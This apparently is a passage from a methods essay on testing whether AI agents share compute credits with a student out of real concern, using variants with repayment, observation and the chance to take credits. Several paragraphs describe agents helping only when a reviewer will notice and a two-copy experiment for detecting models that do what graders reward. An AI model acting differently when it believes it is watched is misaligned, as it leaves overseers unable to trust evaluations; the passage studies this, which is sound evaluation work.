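None of the changes affects how much the credits would help the student, so an agent moved by concern should help equally often in every version. An agent that follows a norm of sharing may help less often when it can take her credits, as List's students did. An agent that hopes for repayment helps only when the student can repay, and one that wants to please a reviewer helps only when it expects a reviewer to notice.

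A model that treats every unusual request as a test might help in 60% of runs in every version, like an agent moved by concern. The tester can check for this by training two copies of the model, as Højmark and colleagues did. One copy learns that graders reward helping outsiders while users want agents to stick to their jobs, and the other learns the reverse. If the first helps in 88% of runs and the second in 14%, the model is mostly doing what it learned graders reward. If the figures are 62% and 57%, what it learned about graders matters little, provided that both copies can recall it when asked.

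An agent that habitually grants any request for help would also give at the same rate in every version. The tester needs a version where the credits wouldn't help the student, perhaps because someone has already captioned the lectures and her job is running by mistake. An agent that wants her to have captions should keep its credits in that version, while one that grants any request would still transfer them.

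A fixed rule of giving credits to people who need them is harder to exclude. The tester could let the agent discover that a wrong setting is doubling the cost of the student's captions. Telling her would cost the agent almost nothing and let her caption all 20 lectures. An agent that cares whether she gets her captions should tell her, but one that follows a rule about sharing credits may make the transfer without mentioning the setting.

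Real agents will probably show mixed motives. Suppose one helps in 60% of baseline runs, 75% when the student can repay, 68% when a reviewer reads transfers and 40% when taking is possible. The prospect of repayment or observation increases helping, but neither can explain the help in the baseline unless the agent expects it there too. The option to take reduces helping by a third from baseline, so concern alone could account for help in at most about 40% of runs. The tester should also record how often the agent takes credits, to check whether a fixed ranking of outcomes could explain the drop. Running all eight combinations of the three features would show whether they interact, such as whether observation matters only when the agent can take credits.

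Because concern predicts no change between versions, a test that uses too few stories will tend to favour it. Suppose the tester writes 50 stories, runs each one in every version, and finds that the change in helping between two versions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across stories. The standard error of the average change is then 20/√50, or about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either way. An observed average change of one point would therefore be compatible with a true change of six. The tester should decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as no change.

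Some failures to help will come from confusion. The tester can ask the agent how many invoices and lectures each choice would complete. The tester can also run a version that tells the agent to help, as Choudhury and colleagues did, to confirm that it knows how to make the transfer.

Before running the test, the tester should also name a longer task in which the results should predict how agents behave. For example, an agent working on a large software project might notice a serious fault in a stranger's code, and reporting it would take time the agent needs for its own work. If agents that seemed to care about the student are no more likely than others to report the fault, the test has not measured a general concern for other people.
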